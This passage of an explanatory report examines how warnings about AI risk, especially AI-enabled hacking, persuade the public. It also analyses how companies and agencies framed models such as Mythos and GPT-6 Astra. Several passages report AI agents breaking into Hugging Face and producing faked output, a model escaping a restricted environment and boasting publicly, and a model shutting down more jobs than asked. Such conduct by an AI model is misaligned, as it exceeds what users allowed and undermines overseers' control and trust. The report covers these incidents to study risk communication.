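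Comparisons between countries are even harder. For *Our Life With AI 2025 Topline* (2026), a survey for Google, Ipsos interviewed about 21,000 adults in 21 countries in September and October 2025. The American participants came from a panel that Ipsos recruits at random, and the rest came from ordinary online panels and river sampling, which recruits people while they browse the web. In countries such as Nigeria and India, people who answer online surveys are probably richer and more urban than most, so a difference from the United States could reflect who was online rather than national opinion. The interviews also ended nine months before the attack on Hugging Face.

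## Which warnings people find convincing

Polls record people's existing fears. Researchers who study warnings try to change people's minds, then measure whether the warning makes them more concerned about a danger, makes the danger seem more plausible, or makes them more willing to act on it. Nobody seems to have compared a warning about AI hacking with one about robots, so the evidence comes from warnings about extinction, jobs, children and, in one case, satellites.

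### Whether talk of extinction crowds out other worries

According to the distraction hypothesis, warnings that AI could wipe out humanity draw attention away from the harm it already does. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that a 2023 *Nature* editorial, to which it replies, urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", and that the *Washington Post* ran a similarly dismissive article a week later. Specialists interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* had the same worry. One pointed out that vivid thought experiments make superintelligence easy to talk about, but that this doesn't show where the greatest risk lies.

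If the hypothesis is right, a warning that sounds like *Terminator* could make people care less about a hospital's locked records.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three online experiments with 10,800 people, 9,300 of them American and 1,500 British. They recorded their hypotheses in advance. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the quality of the writing similar across topics.

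The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. Their ratings rose by 0.28 points on a 1-to-5 scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, or about 7% and 6% of the scale's range. To test whether this distracted people from AI's present harms, Hoes and Gilardi measured the headlines' effect on people's views of those harms.

| Judgement about present harms | Experiment | Scale | Change after extinction headlines | Significant after correction |
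|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause them | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| AI can cause them | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| AI can cause them | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | No |
| They are likely | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| They are likely | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| They would have a large impact | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | Just missed |
| They would have a large impact | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

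The researchers applied the correction because they were testing 69 hypotheses. With that many, three or four would pass the usual significance test by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

Six of the seven changes are increases, the opposite of what the distraction hypothesis predicts. The exception, the fall of 0.42, narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051, against the usual threshold of 0.05). It did not recur in the third experiment, which had more participants. Half the people in the second experiment were British and everyone in the third was American, so a difference between the countries could explain why the results differ, but chance seems more likely.

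Hoes and Gilardi describe their results as being about concern, although none of these three judgements measures it directly. Their main question in the first experiment combined how likely a harm was with how much it would matter, so they separated the two in later experiments. The present harms they name include bias, misinformation and job losses, but not hacking. Extinction stories probably would not reduce fear of hacking either, but this is an extrapolation.

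### Why the result does not settle the argument about funding and laws

Some readers think the experiments settle the question. The commentary *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes* concludes that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she said that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

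The experiments show that a person can worry about two things at once. Ratings make this easy, because raising one score doesn't require lowering another, but institutions have to divide up money and time. If a parliamentary committee can hold ten hearings on AI and gives four to extinction, only six remain for everything else, even though its members and voters may be as worried about biased hiring software as before. However, alarm about extinction might also persuade parliament to hold twenty hearings, which would leave more for other subjects.

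Freire and colleagues also accept that the experiments count against the idea that warnings distract individual people, but they leave open how warnings affect funding, expertise and regulators' attention. They cite Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented social and environmental harms less visible. Settling the question would require tracking budgets, hearings and bills before and after a surge of warnings, and more headline experiments wouldn't help much.

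### Stories about one victim

*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment, led by Tabi Ward for an honours thesis, with 1,794 people from the United States, Britain and Australia. Each person read one short story about an AI risk, such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, a harmful chatbot or the design of chemical weapons. Every story had two versions, one about a single victim and one with statistics on how many people the problem affected.

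Concern rose after every story, and it rose more when the story had a single victim. The difference between the versions was statistically significant but tiny, with a coefficient of 0.06. Participants also found the single-victim stories more vivid, and this accounted for about two-thirds of the difference. The researchers had wondered whether a single victim makes a danger feel more or less controllable, but that contributed almost nothing. (A caption in the write-up has the effect on vividness the wrong way round, apparently by mistake.)

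The vividness result is less certain than the main one. The researchers chose which version had a victim but did not separately control how vivid each version was, so something else about the victim stories could have raised both vividness and concern.

The most compelling story was about a victim of a nerve agent that an AI had designed. It was also the only one that described a hypothetical future rather than something from the news. So a story can raise concern even if the event it describes hasn't happened.

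The write-up lists no story about hacking, but one could easily have a victim as specific as anyone in the experiment, such as a patient whose operation is cancelled because the hospital cannot open her records. Warnings about hacking usually give the number of affected organisations instead. The write-up also mentions that a vivid story can go too far, as the television series *Chernobyl* may have done for nuclear power.

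### What people say would make them act

On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a local representative (*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, 2025). The survey included 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

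The survey used a method called best–worst choice. Each question showed four messages picked at random from a list of 18, and the respondent chose the strongest and the weakest. Everyone answered 15 questions, so each message came up about 3.3 times per person, or about 3,500 times across the survey.

A simple way to score a message is to take the number of times people chose it as best, subtract the number of times they chose it as worst, and divide by the number of times they saw it. If people saw a message 3,500 times and chose it as best 1,200 times and as worst 500 times, its score is 0.2. A message that people pick as best and worst equally often scores zero.

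This method makes people choose between messages, which avoids the common problem of people rating everything as important. But its scores are relative, so they can't show whether all 18 messages would move people to sign a petition or none would. Adding a very strong message to the list would lower the other scores without making those messages any less persuasive. The survey also didn't require anyone to act.

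Messages about jobs ranked first and messages about children second. Those about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, those about inequality and mental health did worse, and those about existential risk came last. According to the abstract, existential risk came last in every demographic group, but in the results it was worst or second worst in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

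Three messages are few to represent a theme, and a single one can shift the average a lot. People so disliked one of the mental health messages, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore," that without it the theme's average would have risen to zero. This is some evidence against the advice to tell vivid personal stories, because of the messages Trippenbach and colleagues quote, this one is the closest to such a story. But it may just have been a bad story. They also found that a message's theme mattered more than the tactic it used.

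Cyber attack was not one of the six themes, and the paper reports no result for hacking, so the survey doesn't show whether hacking would rank above or below existential risk. A message about weapons of mass destruction could mention attacks on computers, but its score would not measure what people thought of hacking alone.

It also matters who ran the survey. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, and their co-authors work for Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. The Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete* presents the paper as joint work by the three organisations. The researchers are open about wanting to mobilise the public, and Seismic had already identified jobs and relationships as promising subjects in its own survey in June 2025. But they also believe AI could cause human extinction, so they had no obvious reason to want the extinction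 message to fail.

Their plan is to start with harms people already care about and hope that the resulting laws also help against larger ones. For instance, a law passed because of suicides linked to chatbots might require safety tests and independent audits, which would also be useful against a catastrophe. They admit that the effort could instead stop at age limits for chatbots.

A later British trial had a similar result for extinction but a different one for jobs. *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that in March 2026 the Social Change Lab had 3,467 British adults read about different AI harms and measured their willingness to act. On an index from 0 to 100, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14. The American themes did not include environmental harm, and none of these four harms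 is hacking, so which subject ranks first again depends partly on which ones are tested.

More than a quarter of the British participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, which is better evidence than a stated intention. The post does not break this figure down by harm, so the signatures do not show which harm was most persuasive. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action.

The post also compares a London protest against extinction risk, which drew about 300 people in February 2026, with a small-town petition in Pennsylvania that collected over 1,800 signatures and stopped a data centre. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because signing a petition takes far less time than attending a protest.

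### Why extinction messages may do badly

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations but concede that applying them to AI is "inferential". Their survey did not isolate any of the three, but its results fit some better than others.

They first suggest that people avoid reminders of death. According to terror management theory, someone who reads that everyone may die will defend themselves by dismissing the message and holding more tightly to what they already believe. But if thoughts of death put people off, they don't do so reliably. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death, and they did moderately well. In the focus groups, people who talked about children kept returning to teenagers who had killed themselves. The nerve-agent story in Ward's experiment is similar evidence.

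Another explanation is that people underestimate exponential growth. If an AI's ability doubles every four months, it will be 64 times as great after two years. Someone who expects it to keep improving by the same amount as in the first four months will expect it to be only 7 times as great, and may find a forecast of runaway AI absurd. But Trippenbach and colleagues did not measure how well people understood growth, and rapid improvement would also speed up job losses, which were the subject of the most successful messages.

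The third explanation is that people respond to dangers they can relate to their own lives. It fits the success of messages about jobs and children best, although some details don't fit neatly. The strongest response to both subjects came from people aged 65 and over, many of whom must be retired, and people without children ranked messages about children second. Perhaps the older respondents were thinking of their grandchildren. If so, the explanation would have to be broadened to include dangers to the people respondents care about.

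The authors themselves mention a difficult case, *The Day After*, the 1983 television film about nuclear war, which they say succeeded in mobilising the public. They explain in a footnote that nuclear war was not remote from experience, because everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many viewers remembered the Second World War. This reconciles the film's success with their third explanation but not with their first, since few films contain more death.

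A simpler possibility is that many people do not think AI will cause extinction, and so have nothing to repress. Participants in the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi rated extinction as less likely than present harms, and Trippenbach and colleagues cite other research with similar results.

If any of these explanations is right, people should find warnings about hacking convincing. Few people associate hacking with death, understanding it requires no sense of exponential growth, and anyone who has had a password stolen can relate to it. But nobody has confirmed these explanations.

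### A real break-in as an argument

If warnings fail because people don't believe them, a real incident might overcome that disbelief. The best evidence is *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), a report by the research firm Engagious on two rounds of focus groups. The firm held separate groups for conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants listen to a script and turn a dial to show how they feel about each part.

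In the first round, on 28 and 29 July 2026, the script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. For the second round, on 13 and 20 August, Engagious replaced the three men's warnings with the story of the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Future dangers that had sounded speculative in July now seemed believable.

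Participants also began to mention films and television, including *2001*, *Terminator*, *I, Robot*, *Mission: Impossible*, *Star Trek* and *Maximum Overdrive*, a 1986 film in which trucks and other machines turn on people. The Hugging Face attack reminded people of robots and killer trucks even though nothing in it had a physical body.

This complicates the idea that the film images and the hacking account compete in people's minds. The students in Budapest mostly used films as shorthand for a danger they thought exaggerated, but here people mentioned films as they were starting to take a danger seriously. A break-in may make the old films seem more relevant, and the films may help people understand a break-in that they cannot see.

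Several things prevent the comparison between July and August from being a proper test:

- The groups were small, as focus groups are, and Engagious reports no scores or numbers of participants. A few talkative people can change the mood of a room.
- Engagious changed other parts of the script. It replaced the argument that AI makes people dumber with the argument that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better. Listeners who liked the opening may have been more receptive to the rest.
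- The new script openly acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction and Hollywood. That could explain the film references without any help from Hugging Face. It may also have disarmed an objection before anyone raised it.
- The company leaders disappeared at the same moment as the incident arrived. Conservatives may have been responding to the absence of Musk, Altman and Amodei.

There is a little evidence on whether the messenger matters. In an online experiment on messages about AI's energy use, Brodeur found that negative messages increased support for regulation, and that it made little difference whether a scientist or a journalist delivered them. But neither sells AI, so the result may not apply to the head of an AI company.

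Engagious sums up its story as a model escaping, hacking others and "engaging in deception". The outside investigators found some faked output but little sign that the agents were trying to deceive people. If deception was what horrified the groups, they might have found a more accurate script less convincing.

Participants in the July groups also supported six specific policies, including government safety tests, compulsory incident reporting and an emergency off switch, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Convincing people of the danger may therefore add less to support for regulation than campaigners expect. Conservatives, however, preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general.

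### An evening at Harvard

Direct argument can also make extinction seem more probable, at least to people who come to hear it. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard event for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on 11 March 2026. Soares, who co-wrote the book, spoke for about 13 minutes. Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience had about 13 minutes for questions.

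About 180 people came, and Kestin and Soares could match the before and after surveys of 89 of them. They asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, a move of only one band on the seven-band answer scale. Most people (54 of the 89) did not change their answer.

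| Had heard the arguments before | People | Gave a higher estimate afterwards | Gave a lower estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% |

This pattern would fit with newcomers having the most to learn, since experts had presumably heard the arguments before. The 20% of experts who became less worried are two people, too few to support much of a conclusion.

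The study had no control group. Everyone heard the same speaker and answered the same questions again about an hour later, and some may have given higher answers to be polite. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If those who left were unconvinced, the rise would look larger than it was. Soares was both the speaker and one of the two researchers.

The audience was also unusual. Before the talk, its median estimate was 50%, compared with the 5% that AI researchers gave in answer to a similar question in 2023, and 93% of the audience already agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. An event like this can strengthen the views of interested people, but it may not convince someone who had never considered going.

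### Making a cyber attack feel close

Only one of these experiments concerned a cyber attack, and the attacker was not an AI. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether people care more about a remote danger after imagining it in their own lives. They built a writing program in which participants answer questions about their circumstances and then continue a story that the program has started about them. An AI model suggests a few words whenever they pause.

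In one experiment, researchers randomly assigned people to three groups. The first group, of 298 people, spent about seven minutes writing about a day on which a cyber attack on satellites disrupted their lives. The second, of 303, read a scenario of such an attack from a NATO workshop. The third, of 293, used the same program as the first group to write about something unrelated, either meeting a celebrity or hearing sounds turn into colours.

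Compared with reading about the attack, writing about it made it feel closer by 0.38 standard deviations and raised support for protecting satellites by 0.54. A randomly chosen writer would be more supportive than a randomly chosen reader about 65% of the time. The measure of support included whether people would vote against a candidate who wanted to cut the funding, so it came close to measuring readiness to act, though it measured only intentions.

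The effect of reading alone may matter more to people who write warnings. The writers' support was 0.67 standard deviations higher than that of the group that wrote about celebrities and colours. Subtracting 0.54 suggests that reading the NATO scenario raised support by only about 0.13. The same calculation for closeness gives an increase of about 0.52. So reading about a cyber attack can make the danger feel much closer while hardly changing what people want done about it.

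The writers' later comments suggest why the exercise worked. About a third of those who gave a substantive reason said it had shown them how much they depended on satellites, often because they pay by card or phone. One had not expected to rely on satellites and realised it while "navigating a night in my life". A cyber attack is hard to picture, but its effects appear in familiar places, such as a supermarket till.

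The exercise also created doubts. Of 78 substantive complaints, 29 were that the story was implausible, and one person called it "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Others said that their story described the disruption without explaining how the attack had caused it or how better security could have prevented it. Someone could therefore finish the exercise more worried without having learned what would help. The program also sometimes got details of people's lives wrong, as when it suggested a call to an aunt who had died.

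An earlier experiment with the same program, about cuts to science funding, made the subject feel closer by almost the same amount but had a much weaker effect on what people supported. Ashkinaze and colleagues think this was because people already had firm opinions about science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellite security. If so, warnings about AI hacking may have worked best before 2026, when few people had heard of it. This is a guess, because the researchers did not vary how firm people's opinions were.

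The researchers measured everything immediately afterwards, and they cannot tell whether the personal details or the act of writing caused the effect. A security agency also cannot ask a whole country to write for seven minutes.

### What a direct test would need

To test whether warnings about hacking convince people more than warnings about robots, researchers would have to vary only the type of danger. Most real warnings differ in other ways too. A typical robot story ends with human extinction and a typical hacking story ends with a stolen database, so people might be responding to the number of victims rather than to the robot.

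Both messages could describe the same hospital, which closes its emergency department for two days, and the death of one named patient. In one version an AI agent has locked the records, and in the other an AI-controlled robot has wrecked the equipment. The messages should have the same length and source, and both should be hypothetical, because real cases of hacking would otherwise give the first message an advantage. Matching the messages this closely has a drawback, since a robot that closes a hospital for two days is not much like the Terminator. A second pair of messages, written as campaigners would write them, would show whether the result holds outside the laboratory.

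A test would need more than one message for each danger, as the sentence about the therapist shows. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) provides a useful model. The study used two scenarios for each of 12 ways in which AI can fail, and randomly assigned each participant to one scenario. Some participants read only how someone was using an AI tool and had to think of a possible harm themselves, while others read what went wrong. Everyone then judged how likely the harm was and said who should deal with it. In a test of cyber and robot messages, the same comparison would distinguish people who cannot imagine a break-in from people who can imagine one but do not believe it would happen.

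Half of each group should also read a sentence admitting that the danger sounds like a film. Engagious made that change along with several others, but here it would be the only difference between the halves. The cyber message should also have versions with and without a human criminal, because people may react differently to a gang that uses AI than to an AI agent that escapes from a test.

Participants should answer separate questions about how likely the harm is, how much it worries them and where it ranks among other problems. Then they should have a chance to act. A petition for AI safety testing would suit both messages, but turning on a second login check helps only against hackers, and households can do little about robots. The researchers should repeat the questions some weeks later, since the persuasive effects that Hackenburg and colleagues measured had mostly faded within months.

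If 20% of people who read the robot message sign the petition and 25% of those who read the cyber message do, a study needs about 1,090 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Testing both messages with and without the sentence about films, plus a control group that reads nothing, makes five groups and requires about 5,450 people. To learn whether the film sentence helps one message five percentage points more than the other, each of the four message groups would have to be about twice as large.

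## How AI companies and security agencies describe cyber danger

Real warnings about AI and hacking differ from one another in almost every way, whereas the messages in an experiment can differ by a single sentence. Many of the real warnings come from the companies that build the models or the government agencies that defend networks. The companies know most about what their models can do, but unlike the agencies, they have something to sell. The agencies often rely on the companies for information, and they write mainly for people who run organisations.

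### GPT-2, the model OpenAI held back

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any passage of text, but declined to release the full version. It said people might use the model to write fake news, impersonate others online or automate spam and phishing. It published a much smaller version at once and larger ones in May and August. When it released the full model in November, it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

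OpenAI had called this an experiment in responsible disclosure. *The Guardian* wrote in its headline that the model "may be too dangerous to release", and people remember it roughly that way.

Critics treat GPT-2 as the original false alarm. The lack of misuse only weakly supports this view, since a slow release that gave people time to prepare could also have prevented misuse. But GPT-2 often became incoherent after a few paragraphs, so it was probably not much use to criminals. OpenAI's warning was a forecast based on samples of the model's writing rather than on a test of whether anyone could do harm with it.

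Amodei co-wrote the GPT-2 paper while he worked at OpenAI. Seven years later, his own company held back a model with much better evidence that it was dangerous, but anyone who remembered GPT-2 had a reason to doubt the danger.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that only selected defenders would get access, under an arrangement called Project Glasswing. Tidy's *AI hacking tools like Mythos can be 'net positive'* describes the project as a way to help governments, large technology companies and banks secure their systems before a general release.

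When a company restricts access to a model, fewer people can check its claims about that model. Everyone else has to rely on the company or on an agency that may only be repeating the company. New Zealand's NCSC, in *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, writes that "Anthropic says" Mythos can find zero-day flaws and turn them into working exploits. It then states, without attribution, that Mythos has already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities. That figure probably came from Anthropic too, but a reader could easily take it for the agency's own finding.

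The announcement was mainly about hackers, but it can also be read as a warning about loss of control. Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, point to incidents in Anthropic's documentation. One early version escaped from a restricted environment and posted about its success on public websites. In another case, the model shut down more jobs than its user had asked it to. Anthropic says nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions.

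Anthropic described Mythos as both its best-aligned model and the one with the greatest alignment-related risk. To explain this, it compared the model to an experienced mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice because people hire the expert for harder climbs. Verma and Tkeshelashvili object that the comparison subtly turns software into a person and makes the risk sound like a choice by adventurous clients. They would compare the public to passengers on an aircraft and the AI to its engine. Their objection is strongest for people who never chose to use Mythos, such as the patients of a hospital whose software it could break into.

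### What a "Critical" rating asserts

In September 2026 OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cyber capability. In OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, the word refers to a level of ability, whereas in everyday English a patient in critical condition is one who may soon die.

Under the 2025 edition of the framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level if it can find and build working zero-day exploits of every severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack from start to finish against well-protected targets, given only a broad goal. The level below, "High", covers models that remove bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. Models rated High need safeguards before release, and those rated Critical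 also need them during development.

A Critical rating therefore describes what a model could do without restraints and determines what precautions the company should take. It doesn't estimate how likely an attack is or how much damage one would do, and it doesn't mean that a customer can get the model to attack anyone.

OpenAI wrote the definition and judged its own model against it, so outside evidence is valuable. In *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) reports that, according to AISI, the Zero Energy results support the Critical rating for both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. The test matches the second part of the definition fairly well, because the models were given only an objective and the network had no planted route through it. But the network was a simulation with nobody defending it, and another assessor might set the threshold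 elsewhere. In tests by the security company Irregular, GPT-6 Astra solved none of the challenges in the top category.

The five hours in Constantin's headline was the fastest of 12 runs, and the median was nearly three times as long. The article does give the median, and its introduction mentions that the safeguards were off, but many people see only the headline. The article's most dramatic words came from a government official, AISI chief executive Henry de Zoete, who had posted that the models "blew through" the institute's new tests the first time it ran them. Mathur instead began with a distinction that is harder to fit into a headline, between breaking into a network and starting inside it.

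### The charge that alarm is marketing

A common criticism is that frightening claims about a model are advertising, because a model that could break into any bank would have to be very capable. Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh, discussed this criticism with the BBC in April 2026, the month of the Mythos announcement. Critics also say that alarm makes the public feel dependent on AI companies, as though only the companies that created the danger could protect people from it.

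CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* reports on an open letter from more than 100 signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warning that hospitals and other organisations could soon be at risk from AI-enabled attacks. Critics can point out that these two companies make the models that could enable such attacks and also sell models for defence.

Whether a company wants to profit from a warning and whether the warning is true are separate questions that need separate evidence. Even if Anthropic had written everything about Mythos to impress investors, the model would still have finished AISI's simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts. A badly designed test would likewise be wrong even if nobody at the company had thought about money.

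Good evidence of a company's motive would include drafts, internal messages, or a record of whether it also issues warnings that reduce its sales. Timing is weaker evidence, because AI companies raise money so often that almost any announcement will fall close to a fundraising round. For example, Anthropic had recently gone public when it announced a discovery about encryption in late 2026, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. A company that restricts a model loses some sales at first, though the restriction may also make customers want the model more.

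Independent tests are much better evidence of whether a claim is true, and they confirmed a good deal, but not all, of what Anthropic claimed about Mythos. AISI tested whether the model could take over a small, weakly defended network, which does not show whether it had found thousands of serious flaws in other people's software. The makers of that software are in the best position to check.

AISI's tests are only partly independent. The institute designs and scores them itself, but it relies on companies to supply unreleased models and switch off their safeguards, so a company could avoid this kind of check by refusing to cooperate. In November 2026, for instance, the institute spent four days testing GPT-6.2 Astra before OpenAI released it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) covers only OpenAI models, though the institute expects to test models from other companies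 later.

A commentary published by RUSI, a British defence think tank, argues that Mythos was not an isolated breakthrough. OpenAI had already introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, and the Chinese company 360 Digital Security Group had reported progress with a similar system. Like Anthropic, both companies have products to sell, so their claims do little to verify Anthropic's. But the claims suggest that the ability would have spread even if Anthropic had said nothing.

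Saying nothing would also have misled people. If Anthropic had given a few banks access to Mythos without telling anyone else, a hospital would have kept installing updates at its usual pace, unaware that it had less and less time to do so. But a company could give that warning in less dramatic language.

The worry about dependence is harder to answer with tests, because it may be justified even if everything the companies say is true. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic decided which defenders got help first. Tidy reports that Richard Horne, the head of Britain's NCSC, says tools like Mythos can be a "net positive" for cyber security if people secure them. That would be good for the public, but one company would still decide who gets help first.

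If the alarm is marketing, it does not seem to work well on the general public. Few Americans trust the leaders of AI companies, and the conservatives in Engagious's focus groups were unmoved by their warnings. Investors and corporate customers may respond differently.

### The Five Eyes warning of June 2026

Six officials from Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand signed the Five Eyes cyber security agencies' joint warning, *The AI shift in cyber risk*, on 22 June 2026. It states, "The timeline is not years, it is months."

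The Five Eyes agencies did not say clearly what would happen in the months their warning referred to. The sentence before the warning predicts that frontier models will exceed the industry's expectations and transform both cyber attack and defence. The agencies later say that assumptions about cyber risk can go out of date in months. Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) took the warning to be about attacks, while CyberScoop took it to be about the public release of models with advanced hacking abilities.

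Attacks had already happened, so they could not have been months away. The agencies write that AI "is already here" and that adversaries are using it. CyberScoop's interpretation is closer to the text, though the agencies do not mention public release in that passage either. Readers of the Computer Weekly headline might think they still had time to wait, the opposite of what the agencies intended.

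The agencies then recommend five actions:

- reduce the number of systems that outsiders can reach
- install security updates faster
- deal with old systems that no longer get updates
- limit and check who has access to important systems
- prepare for a break-in and practise recovering from it

They admit that none of these is new. They also warn that breaches will occur, which is more honest than promising safety and gives managers a reason to practise. But they cite no test result, incident or estimate of damage, so a sceptical company director can rely only on their authority.

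### Britain's warnings

British ministers published an open letter to business leaders in April. Wired-Gov's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* reports that the ministers cited AISI's finding that the capabilities of frontier models were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months before. They recommended the same steps as for traditional attacks.

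The familiar advice fits the alarming trend because most successful attacks exploit simple weaknesses, as the UK government writes in the letter. It adds that organisations with Cyber Essentials, a government-backed security certificate, are significantly less likely to suffer a damaging incident. That may exaggerate the certificate's effect, since organisations that get certified are probably more careful anyway.

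In November the NCSC also judged it "highly likely" that ransomware using AI-powered malware would hit Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028, according to the Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*. On the scale that British intelligence analysts normally use, "highly likely" means a probability of roughly 80 to 90%. The headline's "must expect" leaves out the chance that the attack won't happen. Horne described an unprecedented rise in incidents only as "a real prospect", which is not on the scale, so readers can't tell what probability he had in mind.

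The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) is the best of these warnings. Peter Haigh, the agency's deputy chief technology officer, published it as a blog post on 1 December, alongside the Zero Energy results. Its illustration, a stock image of security software, is weak but better than a picture of a robot.

Haigh begins with a claim, that the result is a significant step up in capability and that the newest models could perhaps take over some British companies' networks. He limits it by stating what the test did not prove. Then he tells organisations what to do, according to Help Net Security:

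- Treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.
- Take systems off the open internet if they don't need to be there, and know who is responsible for the rest.
- Fix security flaws within hours, not days.
- Watch continuously for intruders, and plan how to isolate and restore systems.
- Replace or disconnect internet-facing systems that nobody can scan, update or monitor, and assume until then that intruders may already be inside.
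- Use passkeys where possible, protect administrators' accounts, test backups and rehearse for an attack.

Zero Energy had no security team, and a good one might have stopped the model, which helps to explain why Haigh recommends continuous monitoring. A reader who saw only "AI cracks UK's hardest test" might think that defence was pointless.

The post has weaknesses too. Haigh's forecast about British networks would come true if a single company were compromised, so it gives a business little idea of its own risk. Fixing flaws within hours is also unrealistic for a small firm that shares one IT contractor with five others. Haigh acknowledges that his advice is not new, but Infosecurity Magazine quotes him as saying that the difference is "the urgency with which these need to be implemented and assured". Urgency alone may not persuade organisations that ignored the same advice before.

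Agencies are not always so careful. In August 2026 Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, said that frontier models had shown "human-like deceptive behaviour" on the open internet. Anne Keast-Butler, the head of GCHQ, called AI an "unstoppable force" in LBC's *AI is ‘unstoppable force’ that the UK must harness for good*. She also asked people to make cyber security "10 times more urgent". Both phrases are dramatic, but neither helps a business decide what to fix first.

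### Two American statements about encryption

Agencies can confuse people even when each of their statements is careful. Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. Quantum computers may one day break much of today's encryption, so governments want organisations to adopt newer "post-quantum" methods. In late 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model had made progress on the mathematical problems behind some of these methods.

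The National Security Agency (NSA) said that recent discoveries by AI companies, along with advances in quantum computing, posed a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. But in a joint statement with two other American bodies, it said that recent advances did "not present an immediate and widespread threat". ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* concluded that the agencies could not agree.

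Steve Povolny, of the security company Exabeam, told ITPro that the statements were "answering different questions". One is whether anyone can read well-encrypted data today, and the other is whether spies who collect it now will be able to decrypt it years later. A stolen card number will be worthless by then, but a child's medical records will still be sensitive in 2050. One sentence could have covered both points: nobody can read the data yet, but anything that must stay secret for years should be protected from now on.

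The joint statement also called AI "super intelligence", or SI, which is the American government's current term but an odd choice for a statement meant to reassure people. The agencies consulted the technology companies when forming their view, so here too the official assessment was not fully independent of the companies.

### What an ordinary person can do

The Five Eyes agencies call for a "whole-of-society response", but the five actions they set out are all for organisations. Haigh's post is addressed to "all organisations". Keast-Butler asked for action "from boardrooms to living rooms", but the specific appeals that LBC quotes are to businesses and the technology industry.

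This makes some sense, because most of the systems in question belong to organisations, and a member of the public can't update a hospital's server. But the public hears these warnings too. Someone who learns that AI can take over company networks, and then reads instructions written for network managers, is left worried with nothing to do about it.

Advice for the public appears elsewhere. In April 2026 the NCSC recommended passkeys as consumers' default way to log in. A passkey is a secret stored on a phone or computer, which the owner unlocks with a fingerprint, face or PIN. It works only on the genuine website, so a fake site cannot trick the owner into handing it over. News outlets also turn the warnings into practical guides. Axios published one, *Here's how to secure your digital life as AI security warnings rise* (Scribner, 2026), three days after Haigh's post.

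Households can protect their own accounts and devices by turning on automatic updates, using passkeys or a second login check, and keeping copies of important files. These steps don't protect records that a hospital or the DWP holds, and anyone giving this advice should say so. People can only look out for fraud after a breach of those records, or press the organisation and the government to protect them better.

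### One test result written three ways

The Zero Energy result can show how much depends on the writing. The three texts below are invented, and each describes GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes.

As a machine rebellion:

With its safeguards switched off, OpenAI's newest AI attacked a company and gained control of its network in five hours. It created its own attack tools, and nobody had shown it how to get in. The experts who built the defences had expected them to hold.

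As a company announcement:

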